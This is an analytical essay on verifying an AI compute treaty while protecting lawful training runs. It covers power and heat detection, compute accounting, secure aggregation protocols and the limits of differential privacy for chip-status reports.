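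Heat images come closer to revealing what the compliance reports would. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports on an image of a bitcoin mine from SatVu, a company that measures heat from orbit. SatVu says the image shows which substations and cooling systems are under load. Such images would help tell a busy building from an idle one, and a verifier could use them as evidence against a state that reported chips as idle while the building ran hot. They would not expose a forbidden training run that the state had labelled as permitted AI work, such as serving users, because that work also produces heat.

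Intercepting network traffic is less promising. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that a training run's distinctive traffic stays on the data centre's internal network, where an outsider can't see it. A run spread across several sites would have to send some of its data over outside lines, which might give a rival a better chance. Spies, leaks and whistleblowers, which Scher and Thiergart list among the ways to check an agreement, could reveal a start date directly. But no state can count on having such a source inside a rival's programme, whereas verdicts would arrive on schedule.

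### What power measurements add

The chips in a training run compute and exchange data in step, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm that a meter can pick up. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a meter on a whole facility could detect this rhythm. They simulated the power use of data centres in which one large job took 90% of the AI power. That job was a training run in some simulations and inference in others, with smaller training jobs running in the background in both.

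The detection software divides five minutes of readings into short overlapping pieces and looks for a rhythm that persists across them, even if it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, so the totals on an electricity bill would be too coarse to use.

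A false-alarm rate of 1% per five minutes means about three false alarms a day at each site. Combining the evidence over a whole day brought the rate down to roughly one in a thousand. Even then, the alarm only shows that a rhythm is present, and some large batches of inference work and the power controls on certain chips also produce one.

These results come entirely from simulation, and real runs may differ. The software looked for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, far shorter than Meta's 20-second training steps. A step that long may contain faster cycles that the meter could pick up. If it doesn't, the verifier would have to search for slower cycles, which requires longer recordings.

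In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) worked with real hardware but only one chip. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran one of 17 AI models, did one of 24 other computing tasks or sat idle. Their software separated training from inference and from everything else with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. The weight update at the end of a training step was the easiest moment to recognise. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) has since used a similar probe on one H200 to flag work that departs from what an operator declared.

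An operator can disguise training from either kind of sensor, but usually at a considerable cost in speed or extra computing.

Power readings are much less useful for measuring a run's size. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation a power record could fail to rule out if the operator was trying to mislead the verifier. For Nvidia's A100 chips, the worst case was 116% of the maximum computation the machine could have done in the number format the operator declared. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. It fell to 5.9% under the paper's strictest conditions, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work.

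A rival acting alone would struggle to get either kind of reading. Probing a chip requires physical access and probably constant monitoring on site. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that power monitoring requires the electricity company's cooperation. A spy might do without that cooperation, but a treaty verifier is the most likely owner of a suitable meter.

A reporting state should therefore consider meters and verdicts together. If the treaty gave the verifier live readings from a fast meter at every large site, the verifier could date the start and end of many runs to within minutes, and spending money to hide those dates in the verdicts would be pointless. The meter would also be a poor fit for a treaty that only sets a ceiling, because it would reveal lawful runs below the ceiling as readily as forbidden ones above it, and the verifier couldn't tell them apart from the readings.

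### Should size and timing be secret at all?

Some people would avoid the problem by requiring states to declare their large runs, which Shavit's system could support. The United States briefly had a domestic version of this requirement. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Kimpson et al.).

The case for declaring training runs is that it gives the verifier something to check. If a state has announced a run of 50,000 chips from March to May, the verifier expects the chips to change status together in March, but a second joint change in April needs an explanation. Without the announcement, both changes are ambiguous, and a frightened government may assume the worst about each. A declaration is also simpler than cryptography that hides the same facts, and much of the information comes out anyway, at least for commercial models.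 On this view, a state that won't reveal the size and dates of its largest runs isn't ready for a serious agreement.

The case for secrecy depends on the difference between knowing about a run while it is under way and learning of it afterwards. Theft, sabotage and racing all require current information. A saboteur, for instance, gains most by striking late in a run, when there is the most work to lose, and a public map of data centres doesn't show when that is. The American rule is a weak precedent because developers reported to their own government, not to a rival.

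Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern partly different facts. The verifier mainly needs to know whether a run is above the limit, and to know in time to respond. A saboteur needs the site and the current date. An agreement could therefore require a state to declare that a run stays below the limit but let it withhold the run's exact size and location. The start date is harder to handle this way, because early warning helps both the verifier and the saboteur.

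Late disclosure has the same drawback as long intervals between verdicts. If a state disclosed each run six months after it began, a lawful 90-day run would have ended three months before the rival heard of it. A forbidden run of the same length with false verdicts would also have ended by then, and the state would already have the trained model.

### How nuclear agreements divided the information

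New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, combined early notice with delayed and incomplete data. It took effect in February 2011, and the two countries extended it for five years in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty's Protocol, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, has one part on notifications and another on telemetry, the measurements a missile broadcasts during a test flight.

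The telemetry annex, also published by the U.S. Department of Defense, let the launching country choose which flights to put forward for sharing. For those flights, it had to list the broadcast frequencies in its launch notification, and it could not encrypt the data or block access to the signal. For all other flights, it could hide the telemetry by any method. The two countries never exchanged data from the re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry the warheads.

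The two countries exchanged telemetry recordings through diplomatic channels, simultaneously and within 60 days after a decision by a joint commission. Each recording came with a description of the data format and, where possible, an explanation of any gaps. The countries also had to agree on how much telemetry each would provide, which they did in the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 2* (2012).

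A chip treaty could follow the same order, with notice before a large run, operating records some months later, and no access to the weights or training data. But a state risks less by announcing a missile launch than by announcing a training run. Early-warning satellites can detect the launch anyway, and the flight ends within about half an hour, which leaves no time to interfere. Notice of a training run would reveal something a rival might otherwise miss, and the rival would then have months to interfere.

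The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, faces a similar conflict with its remote cameras and sensors. Its 1997 Model Additional Protocol allows these devices to send data to the agency automatically, but the arrangements must take account of the need to protect commercially sensitive information.

Iran's case shows the danger of delaying the handover of records. In February 2021, Iran and the agency agreed that some of the cameras would keep recording but that Iran would hold the recordings for the time being. Iran removed many of the cameras in June 2022, and the agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production of centrifuges. A state under a chip treaty could lower this risk by handing over encrypted records at once and the key later. The state could then no longer rewrite the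 records, but it could still withhold the key.

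## Does reporting only a total hide the run?

Reporting only a total hides which chips are in a run, but it doesn't hide the run if the total counts something that changes when a run begins. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets a receiver learn a total without learning any single contribution, would stop the verifier from following individual chips and linking those that change status at the same time. But if the total were a weekly count of chips in large training runs, it would jump by 50,000 when the example run began, and the verifier could see the run's size and starting week without statistical analysis.

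### Masks that cancel

Suppose chips A, B and C each hold a 1 if they are in a large run and a 0 if they aren't. Each pair of chips secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask. One chip in the pair adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 102 becomes 2 and −69 becomes 31.

| Chip | True value | Masks | Message sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +37 (shared with B), +12 (shared with C) | 50 |
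| B | 0 | −37 (shared with A), +58 (shared with C) | 21 |
| C | 1 | −12 (shared with A), −58 (shared with B) | 31 |

The messages add up to 102, which wraps around to 2, the correct count. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. A single message is useless to anyone who doesn't know its masks.

The receiver could still cheat by posing as the other chips when the chips agree on their masks. Systems of this type need either a receiver that behaves honestly while the chips exchange keys or an independent directory of every participant's key (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024, *Willow*). A treaty's register of guarantee processors could serve as that directory. The verifier also has to trust the guarantee processors, because the total is only as accurate as the values that go into it.

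### Splitting each report between two servers

Another method splits each chip's value between two servers run by different organisations. A chip with the value 1 might send 64 to the first server and 37 to the second, which add up to 101 and wrap around to 1. Each server adds up the pieces it receives, and the two subtotals together give the count. Prio works this way, as does its successor Whisper, which Rathee, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Private Analytics via Streaming, Sketching, and Silently Verifiable Proofs*.

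Each device also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its value is allowed without revealing the value. Otherwise, a state under a treaty could hack one guarantee processor, enter −50,000 and cancel out a whole 50,000-chip run. The proof limits each hacked chip to changing a 1 to a 0, so the state would have to hack all 50,000 to hide the run completely.

The values stay private as long as one server is honest. The Internet Security Research Group, a non-profit, has run the second server for both Mozilla and the US National Institutes of Health. Between rival states, the obvious choice is for the reporting state to run one server and the verifier the other. The reporting state then doesn't have to trust anyone else with its secrets, because it can make sure its own server doesn't share them with the verifier.

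The verifier cannot easily be sure that the total is right. Prio and its successors protect the total against dishonest devices, but not against a dishonest server. A company that collects statistics about its own product wants an accurate total, but a state with a forbidden run has a reason to falsify it. The state's server could subtract 50,000 from its subtotal without the verifier noticing, because an honest subtotal also looks random.

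*Heli*, a newer system by Lehmkuhl, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2026), has the same weakness. A "heavy" server does nearly all the work, checking the proofs and combining the encrypted values, and a "light" server only decrypts the result. If the reporting state ran the heavy server and had hacked one chip, it could skip the proof check and let that chip enter −50,000. If it ran the light server, it could announce a false total. Lehmkuhl and colleagues state that Heli doesn't guarantee a correct result if either server is malicious.

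Two neutral countries could run the servers, but the state's secrets would then depend on those countries never pooling their data. Secure hardware could also help. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* combines encrypted addition with hardware that proves which software it is running, so every participant can check that the server follows the published protocol. But rival states would both have to trust that hardware, much as they would the guarantee processors.

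A treaty might not need a second server. Phone users want to hide their data from everyone, but a reporting state already knows what its own chips are doing. Each guarantee processor could sign a commitment, a sealed number that nobody can later change. With a suitable type of commitment, the verifier can combine all 200,000 into one sealed total, and the state can open that total while leaving the individual values sealed. The verifier would know that the total was the true sum of the signed values and that no chip was missing. At roughly 100 bytes per chip, the commitments and signatures would come to about 20 MB a week. The chips would still have to prove that their values were allowed.

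### What a total gives away

Suppose 30,000 of the fleet's chips are already in other large runs when the example run begins. The weekly count rises from 30,000 to 80,000, stays there for about 13 weeks and falls back. The verifier learns when the run started to within a week, how long it lasted and exactly how many chips it used. In the earlier example, counting status changes gave the size only to within about 5%, so an exact total can reveal more about a run's size than individual verdicts do.

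A state could hide the jump by starting the run in the week another run of the same size ended. It could hide a forbidden run the same way.

Reporting the count in broad bands partly hides the run. With bands of 100,000, a run of 50,000 chips moves the count into a new band about half the time, depending on how close the count was to a boundary. When the count changes band, the verifier learns which week the chips joined but only roughly how many. Bands of 25,000 would hide little more than an exact count. The run would always move the count up by two bands, so the verifier would learn that between 25,000 and 75,000 chips had joined.

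The third option is to report a single yes-or-no answer to "Is every chip accounted for and within the rules?" Whisper supports this kind of question as well as sums. In one common method, each compliant chip contributes zero and any other chip contributes a large random number. The total is zero if every chip complied, and any other total shows that at least one didn't, without revealing how many.

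| What the verifier receives | When a lawful run of 50,000 chips begins | If a run breaks the rules and the processors work | If hacked processors sign false verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count of chips in large runs | Learns the week and the size | Can estimate the run's total FLOP from the count and the dates | Sees no change if the chips report other work |
| Count in bands of 100,000 | Learns the week about half the time | Can make only a rough estimate | Sees no change |
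| One yes or no | Learns nothing | Receives a "no" | Receives a "yes" |

The single answer hides a lawful run best, and it also reveals a forbidden run if the guarantee processors work. But verifiers can't check it against other evidence, the way they could check a count of idle chips against heat images of the data centres. If the processors were hacked, the answer would therefore hide a forbidden run just as well as a lawful one.

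### Compute accounting

A "yes" is useful only if compute accounting explains nearly all the fleet's chip time. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart describe two kinds of evidence that a state could offer. One is positive evidence, such as the verifier rerunning part of a declared job and getting the same result. The other is negative evidence, such as a group of chips having such a slow connection to the outside that it can't be part of a large run, whatever else it is doing.

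Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that there is no simple way to tell how fast a chip is computing, even with physical measurements. Utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. One of their methods converts declared work into chip time:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

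Suppose an honest state trains models on the whole example fleet at 40% utilisation, but the verifier assumes that a skilled operator would reach 50%. The declared work then accounts for only 80% of the chip time. The other 20% is equivalent to 40,000 chips, which at 50% utilisation could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so the state could not show that it had stayed below a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the verifier instead assumed 40% and the state secretly reached 50%, the declared work would appear to account for all the chip time, even though the state had 40,000 chips free for a forbidden run.

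Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier should assume a utilisation that operators can reach in practice and offer technical help to any state that falls short. They also suggest checking for unexpected patterns in power use, which might show that an operator has become more efficient than it admitted.

Repeated calculations are another source of error. To save memory, chips often recalculate intermediate results during training instead of storing them. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A verifier who accepts that gap as normal could miss hidden work of the same size.

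Guarantee processors could avoid much of this guesswork by counting operations directly. The signed receipts in the flexHEG design would let a state combine many devices' claims into one statement that a run's total FLOP stayed below a limit. Petrie and colleagues warn that the processors need detailed records to avoid counting the same work twice. They also warn that a developer might bring in the results of uncounted computation by disguising them as training data, though they think this problem is probably solvable.

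### Choosing the question

*How to Catch a GPU* defines a compute threshold as the amount of computation above which a violation becomes possible. This suggests asking whether every declared run stayed below the threshold, and whether the unexplained chip time over the past year is too small for a run above it. A "yes" to both would establish compliance without revealing how many chips were training or when they started, provided the guarantee processors were sound and the register included every chip.

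The question has to allow for some unexplained time. Some servers in a large fleet are always broken, so the answer to a strict "Did every chip report?" would practically always be "no". At the failure rate Kokolis and colleagues measured on their larger cluster, a fleet of 200,000 chips in eight-chip servers would have about 160 server failures a day. If each failure stopped a server's reports for a day, about 1,300 chips would be missing from the reports at any time.

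In the worst case, every missing chip is an H100 working at full speed with 8-bit numbers. At that rate, 1,500 chips could perform about 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, just under a limit of 10²⁶. The treaty could therefore safely tolerate 1,500 missing chips over one year, but a compliant fleet would exceed that number by chance in about one week in 40. Late reports could resolve most of these false alarms, since a repaired server's guarantee processor might be able to prove that its chips had been off.

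Systems that only add numbers can't easily apply such a tolerance in secret, because they would reveal the number of missing chips to the servers before the servers compared it with 1,500. The guarantee processors could do the comparison instead. They would combine their signed counts server by server and building by building, and release only the final answer, which they might sign jointly.

### Subtracting one total from another

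Totals that are harmless separately can reveal a secret together if they cover overlapping groups. Suppose the verifier receives one weekly count of all chips in large runs and another of only those more than a year old, because the treaty has a special rule for old devices. If all the newer chips are at one site, subtracting the second count from the first shows how many of them are in large runs. In the extreme case, a total for 200,000 chips minus a total for 199,999 of them shows whether the remaining chip is in a large run.

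Encryption doesn't prevent this, because both totals are correct and the verifier is entitled to both. The treaty would have to fix the groups in advance and require every new total to be checked against those already released. Yes-or-no answers are much safer because subtracting one "yes" from another reveals nothing. However, a "yes" for one group and a "no" for a slightly larger one would point to the chips that only the larger group includes.

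### When chips drop out

If C in the three-chip example fails before it reports, the masks that A and B share with C no longer cancel, so the messages from A and B add up to 71 instead of 1. The receiver can ask A and B to reveal those two masks, 12 and 58, and subtract them to get the correct count for the remaining chips.

But if C was only slow and its message of 31 arrives later, the receiver can use the same two masks to work out that C's value is 1. A dishonest receiver could do this on purpose by pretending that C's message never came. Protocols of this type therefore also give each chip a private mask. Bell-Clark and colleagues explain that the receiver recovers the private mask of a chip that reported, or the shared masks of one that didn't. The protocol is safe only if the receiver never gets both for the same chip.

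*Cryptonite* (Karl, Takeshita and Jung, 2021) describes a more general version of this attack. An aggregator that can compute the sum without some of the participants can leave out different ones each time and subtract the results to find individual values. Bringing in an outsider to supply the missing data doesn't help if the aggregator can lie about who is missing. The random noise needed to stop the attack grows with the number of participants, so *Cryptonite* uses secure hardware instead. In Heli, the light server releases only one result per reporting period, which also prevents repeated subtraction as long as that server is honest.

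These protections don't hide which chips failed to report. Heli's heavy server has to send the light server a list of the devices that are offline. If all the chips at a site stopped reporting during a power outage, the verifier could tell, even though every value was encrypted. A state could avoid this by giving its guarantee processors enough backup power to keep reporting through a short outage.

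Allowing for dropouts also lets a cheat hide chips. Lehmkuhl and colleagues point out that if the servers agree to proceed when up to a certain number of devices are offline, a malicious heavy server can leave out that many without anyone noticing. Their main tests assume that 10% of devices are missing, which is reasonable for phones. In the example fleet, 10% is 20,000 chips, enough to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in less than five months at 40% utilisation, so a treaty would have to set a much lower limit.

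### Following people through totals

Totals published week after week can reveal more than any single total. In *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reconstructed the movements of individual phone users from only the number of people near each mobile phone mast every half hour. The data covered one week for 100,000 customers of a phone network and two weeks for 15,500 users of an app, all in one Chinese city.

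The method relies on people's habits. It assumes that people stay where they are at night. For the daytime, it predicts each person's next position from their last movement, then matches the predictions to the published counts with as little total error as possible. Finally, it joins each day's path to the most similar path from the next day. The reconstructed paths had the right mast 73% of the time for the network's customers and 91% of the time for the app's users.

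Making the data coarser gave only limited protection. When Xu and colleagues replaced masts with whole districts, accuracy for the network's customers rose from 73% to 89%, because a person's district is easier to predict than their nearest mast. The paths did become less distinctive, with a person's two most visited places identifying 62% of them, down from 95%. Lengthening the periods from half an hour to three hours also raised accuracy, to 82%.

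These figures are probably too high for most data. In *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the attack and tested it on public records of 37 to 43 people in Beijing and 197 taxis in Porto. The original method was right at most 41% of the time. An improved version reached 54% for the people and 32% for the taxis. D'Silva and colleagues concluded that the earlier claims may have been overly ambitious, though their own datasets were small and needed a lot of adjustment.

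Chips don't commute, but they do move between labels. Imagine a treaty that publishes how many chips are idle, serving users or training each week:

| Label | Week 11 | Week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 50,000 | 30,000 |
| Serving users | 120,000 | 90,000 |
| Training | 30,000 | 80,000 |

The simplest explanation is that 20,000 idle chips and 30,000 that had been serving users have joined a training run. The attack on phone data needs complete counts for a fixed group, which D'Silva and colleagues had trouble finding in public data. A treaty would supply these counts, because the verifier wants every registered chip accounted for. Chips in a run also keep the same label for months, so their labels are even easier to predict than the locations of sleeping people.

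In the phone attack, the researchers could tell people apart because their habits differed. Thousands of chips in the same run behave alike, so the verifier couldn't follow one chip through the totals. It doesn't need to, because the secret is what the whole group is doing.

### What it would cost

Secure aggregation for a fleet of this size would require few resources. The last column below scales the published figures to 200,000 chips, assuming resource use rises in proportion to the number of devices.

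| System | Published test | Published cost | Equivalent for 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heli, heavy server | 32 yes-or-no values from each of 10 million devices, with 10% missing | $1.13 per round | About 2 cents |
| Heli, light server | The same | 0.000025 cents per round | Practically nothing |
| Whisper | 1,024 numbers from each of 100,000 devices, with 1% dishonest | 303 KB uploaded per device | About 61 GB of uploads |
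| Willow | 100,000 numbers from each device | Under 500 KB uploaded and 0.4 seconds of server computing per device | Under 100 GB of uploads and about 23 hours of computing |

With Heli, a year of weekly reports would cost a little over a dollar in cloud computing, and a year of hourly reports would cost about $200. Registering the chips would take the light server about three minutes. The figures for Whisper and Willow are far higher than a treaty would need, because a chip might report only a handful of numbers.

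Whisper mainly reduces the traffic between servers. In the test above, each server sent the other 0.2 MB, compared with 415 MB for a current version of Prio. *TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026) also aims to make two-server systems more efficient, for machine-learning tasks in which each device may send tens of millions of numbers. A chip treaty wouldn't benefit much from these improvements.

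Willow divides trust between a server and a committee. Each device sends a single message to the server, and the committee helps decrypt the total. Bell-Clark and colleagues tested it with 100 committee members. If the server might cheat, a second group checks that it has counted each device at most once. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a version with less work for the committee.

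The system needs more than half of the committee to be honest, so giving two rivals 50 seats each wouldn't work. With 40 seats each and 20 for neutral countries, neither rival could decrypt individual reports without help from neutral members. A dishonest member could still stop the protocol from producing a result. The treaty would have to specify what happens then, because a state would know in advance if its total was incriminating and could have its members block the result.

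### National totals or site totals?

A weekly count for each site would reveal where the run was as soon as one site's count jumped. A national count hides the location better, but may not hide it well. If a run uses 50,000 chips at a single site, a fleet of 200,000 chips has at most four sites that could hold it. A verifier could identify those sites by learning the run's size from the national count and checking a register that shows how many chips each site has. If the national count then fell by 50,000 during a publicly reported power cut at one of them, the verifier would know which site it was.

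A yes-or-no answer for each site would avoid this problem. As long as every site answered "yes", the verifier would learn nothing about where the lawful runs were, and if one answered "no", inspectors would know where to go. But each site's tolerance for missing chips would have to be small. If ten sites could each have 1,500 chips unaccounted for, a state could use 15,000 for a forbidden run. To keep the national limit at 1,500, a site with 20,000 chips could have only 150 missing. It would have about 130 missing on average, and random variation would push it over the limit roughly one week in four.

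The verifier could instead ask for a single national answer each week and ask about individual sites only after a "no". An honest state would then have to answer for separate sites only about once a year, and the treaty could let it send any late reports first.

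## Can random noise hide a run without blinding the verifier?

Adding random noise to a published total can hide a run from a spy, but it hides the run equally well from the verifier. Requiring only that lawful runs look alike avoids this problem, because a forbidden run may still stand out.

### What epsilon promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on one protected fact. Take two versions of the same records, D and D′, that differ in one entry, such as one chip's label. A method K that adds noise before publishing is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

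Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

Changing one entry can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, where ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.1, so the result reveals almost nothing about the entry. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 5 it is 148. Dwork, Naor and colleagues call the choice of ε a social question in *Differential Privacy Under Continual Observation* (2010). They think of values such as 0.01 or 0.1, and sometimes ln 2 or ln 3, which allow a factor of two or three.

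The standard way to add noise to a count is to use Laplace noise, a random number that is usually close to zero. Its scale b sets how quickly larger values become rare, and its standard deviation is √2 × b. One chip can change a count by at most one, so a scale of 1/ε is enough to protect that chip. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 chips.

That does not hide a training run. When the example run begins, the weekly count of chips in large runs rises from 30,000 to 80,000, and the verifier would read a number within a few chips of 80,000.

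### Hiding 50,000 chips

The noise needed to hide a run depends on how many chips the run uses. If it uses k chips, adding it to the fleet's records one chip at a time takes k changes. Each change can multiply the probability of a result by up to e^ε, so together they can multiply it by up to e^(kε). *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Harrison and Leeman, 2026) states this rule, called group privacy, as a lemma. With ε = 1 and 50,000 chips, the factor has more than 21,000 digits, so the guarantee puts no practical limit on what the results can reveal about the run.

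To bring the factor for the whole group back down to e^ε, the method must give each chip only 1/k of the original ε. The noise scale becomes:

b = k / ε

For the example run with ε = 1, b is 50,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 71,000 chips, more than a third of the fleet. If 30,000 chips were in large runs, the reported number would be negative in about 27% of weeks.

### Why the verifier loses too

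Suppose the verifier decides in advance which reports will make it raise an alarm. Call that set A. The false-alarm rate f is the probability of a report in A when there is no run, and the detection rate d is the probability of one when there is. If the noise makes the two situations ε-indistinguishable, the definition applies to A like any other set of results:

d = Pr[A, with the run] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A, without the run] = e^ε × f

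With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the verifier can detect at most 2.7% of runs. If it ignored the reports and raised an alarm at random in 1% of cases, it would detect 1%.

Better statistics can't get around this. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a paper on the 2020 US census, points out that the limit on a test's power holds for every ε-differentially private method. A different type of noise wouldn't help much either. Suppose the verifier wants the count to be right to within 25,000 chips, and let p be the chance that it is. The count exceeds 55,000 with probability at least p if there is a run, and at most 1 − p if there isn't. The privacy guarantee lets these probabilities differ by a factor of at most e, so p can't exceed e × (1 − p), which limits it to 73%. With Laplace noise, p is only 39%.

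Raising ε helps both the verifier and a spy. At ε = 3, the verifier could detect up to 20% of runs with the same false-alarm rate, which is still poor. But a spy who had thought there was a 20% chance of a run could become 83% sure after a single report, compared with at most 40% at ε = 1.

A common variant lets the guarantee fail by a small probability δ. The bound then becomes d ≤ e^ε × f + δ, which follows from a pair of inequalities in *Modulated learning for private and distributed regression* (2026). A tiny δ barely changes the bound for one entry, but δ also grows with the size of the group. Harrison and Leeman mention a "catastrophe mechanism" that publishes the raw data of one person chosen at random from n people. It still satisfies the definition, with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. In the example fleet, this mechanism would reveal the label of one random chip, with δ = 1/200,000. For a run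 of 50,000 chips, δ rises to 25%, which is the chance that the chosen chip is in the run.

### Repeated reports

If the verifier receives 13 weekly reports instead of one, each with fresh noise, their values of ε add up. Thirteen reports at ε = 1 give a total ε of 13, and e^13 is about 440,000. The verifier or a spy can average the reports, which reduces the error from 71,000 chips to about 20,000, so a lasting rise of 50,000 chips starts to become detectable. With hourly reports over 90 days, the error would fall to about 1,500 chips.

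Reusing the same noise every week would be worse, because subtracting one week's report from the next would cancel the noise and leave a jump of exactly 50,000.

The state could add 13 times as much noise to each weekly report, which would bring the total ε back to 1. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 920,000 chips, while the fleet has 200,000.

Dwork and colleagues studied this problem, which they call continual observation. Their example was a website where people checked whether they had symptoms of swine flu and health officials might want a running count of cases. They distinguish event-level privacy, which hides one visit to the site, from user-level privacy, which hides everything one person does there. A weekly count of busy chips needs something closer to user-level privacy, because the same run affects every report until it ends.

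Their counter needs much less noise than a method that adds a separate large dose to every running total. Chan, Shi and Song (2010) independently developed a similar counter, and both are versions of what is now called the binary tree mechanism. It adds noise to the count for each block of time and builds each running total from a few blocks. The total after seven weeks, for example, is the sum of the noisy counts for weeks 1–4, weeks 5–6 and week 7. Over eight weeks, an event in week 1 affects all eight running totals but only four blocks: week 1, weeks 1–2, weeks 1–4 and weeks 1–8. The number of blocks an event can affect grows with the logarithm of the number of reports, so doubling the number of reports adds only one block.

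A treaty could use this method by treating the number of chips in large runs as a running total of those that have joined minus those that have left. A run then consists of two events, however long it lasts. For 13 weekly reports, this is no improvement on adding 13 times the noise. For 2,160 hourly reports, it cuts the standard deviation from about 150 million chips to less than 6 million, which is still 28 times the number of chips.

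In 2026, two groups proved that no method can do fundamentally better. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) shows that the worst error over n reports must grow at least as fast as (log n)²/ε when δ is zero. This holds even if the method knows all the data in advance, so a state that planned its training schedule years ahead would gain at most a constant factor. Harrison and Leeman extended the result to average errors and to nonzero δ. According to *On GPT Astra's Proof of Lower Bound on Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Upadhyay, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found their proof.

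These theorems describe how the error grows but leave the constants open, so they don't give a figure for a particular fleet. Harrison and Leeman also cover the extreme case where the privacy requirement is very strict relative to the number of reports. In that case, no method has a lower error, up to a constant, than reporting zero every time. The example fleet is in a similar position, since always reporting 100,000 would never be wrong by more than 100,000 chips.

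### Chips that move together

People often explain differential privacy as a guarantee that the published result changes a rival's odds about any one entry by at most a factor of e^ε, whatever the rival believed beforehand. In *Pufferfish*, Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that this guarantee holds when the entries are independent but can fail when they are correlated.

The records of chips in a training run are almost perfectly correlated. Suppose a rival knows that a particular chip always joins large runs with the same 49,999 others. If the count has only enough noise to protect one chip, the rival can infer from a jump of 50,000 that this chip has started training. The formula still holds because switching that chip alone would hardly change the count, but in practice the chip always switches with the other 49,999.

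*One-sided Differential Privacy* (Doudalis et al., 2017) gives a similar example, in which an adversary knows that either all the records in a database are sensitive or none are. The adversary can then learn the status of every record from a noisy count of the non-sensitive ones.

Protecting against every possible correlation isn't practical either. Kifer and Machanavajjhala's earlier "no free lunch" theorem shows that a method that assumes nothing about the adversary's beliefs must make all possible sets of records look alike, which makes its output useless.

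The usual remedy, according to *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025), is to treat a correlated group as a single entry. For the example run, that again means noise on the scale of 50,000 chips. More flexible methods can use less noise when the correlation is only partial, but here they would reduce the noise only slightly because nearly all the run's chips change together.

### Hiding lawful runs only from one another

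The detection bound depends on the assumption that reports must look alike whether or not the run takes place. A treaty needs them to look alike only when the run is lawful.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala's Pufferfish framework lets its users specify a list of potential secrets, the pairs of secrets that nobody should be able to tell apart, and the beliefs that an adversary might plausibly hold. In one example, the pair is "Bob has cancer" and "Bob has AIDS". If "Bob is healthy" and "Bob is not healthy" are not also a pair, the published data may reveal that Bob is ill but not which of the two diseases he has.

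A treaty could do the same with histories, meaning complete accounts of what the fleet did over a period. For every two lawful histories h and h′, and every possible series of reports r, it would require:

Pr[r, given h] ≤ e^ε × Pr[r, given h′]

Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, one lawful history might contain no large run, and another might contain a 90-day run on 25,000 chips that uses 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The reports must look alike in both cases. The example run on 50,000 chips uses 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it is forbidden. No inequality limits how much its reports can differ from those of a lawful history, so the verifier may detect it every time.

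The simplest report that meets this rule is a single yes or no, which needs no noise. Every lawful history produces the same "yes", so ε is zero.

Noise becomes useful when a system can only add numbers, as with most secure aggregation, and so can't apply a tolerance in secret. With the tolerance of 1,500 missing chips, two lawful counts can differ by at most 1,500, so at ε = 1 the noise needs a scale of 1,500 rather than 50,000. If the verifier raised an alarm whenever the noisy count exceeded 7,400, a compliant fleet would cause a false alarm in at most 1% of weeks. A forbidden 90-day run on 32,000 unreported chips would set off the alarm practically every week. A slower run that left 7,900 chips missing would set it off in about 64% of weeks.

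The noise only has to cover the range of lawful values, so it works well when that range is narrow and violations lie far outside it. This is true of the number of missing chips, but not of the number of chips in large runs, which could lawfully be anything from zero to the whole fleet. Weekly reports would still gradually reveal the average number of missing chips, though this average is more informative about breakdowns than about training.

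### The one-sided version

One-sided differential privacy offers similar but weaker protection. Doudalis and colleagues designed it for databases in which a policy marks only some records as sensitive. Their example is a building that tracks people's locations but withholds the location of anyone in the smokers' lounge. If the lounge is the only sensitive place, withholding Bob's location reveals that he is there. Doudalis and colleagues call this an exclusion attack. A state that published the use of all its chips except those in secret lawful runs would expose the runs in the same way.

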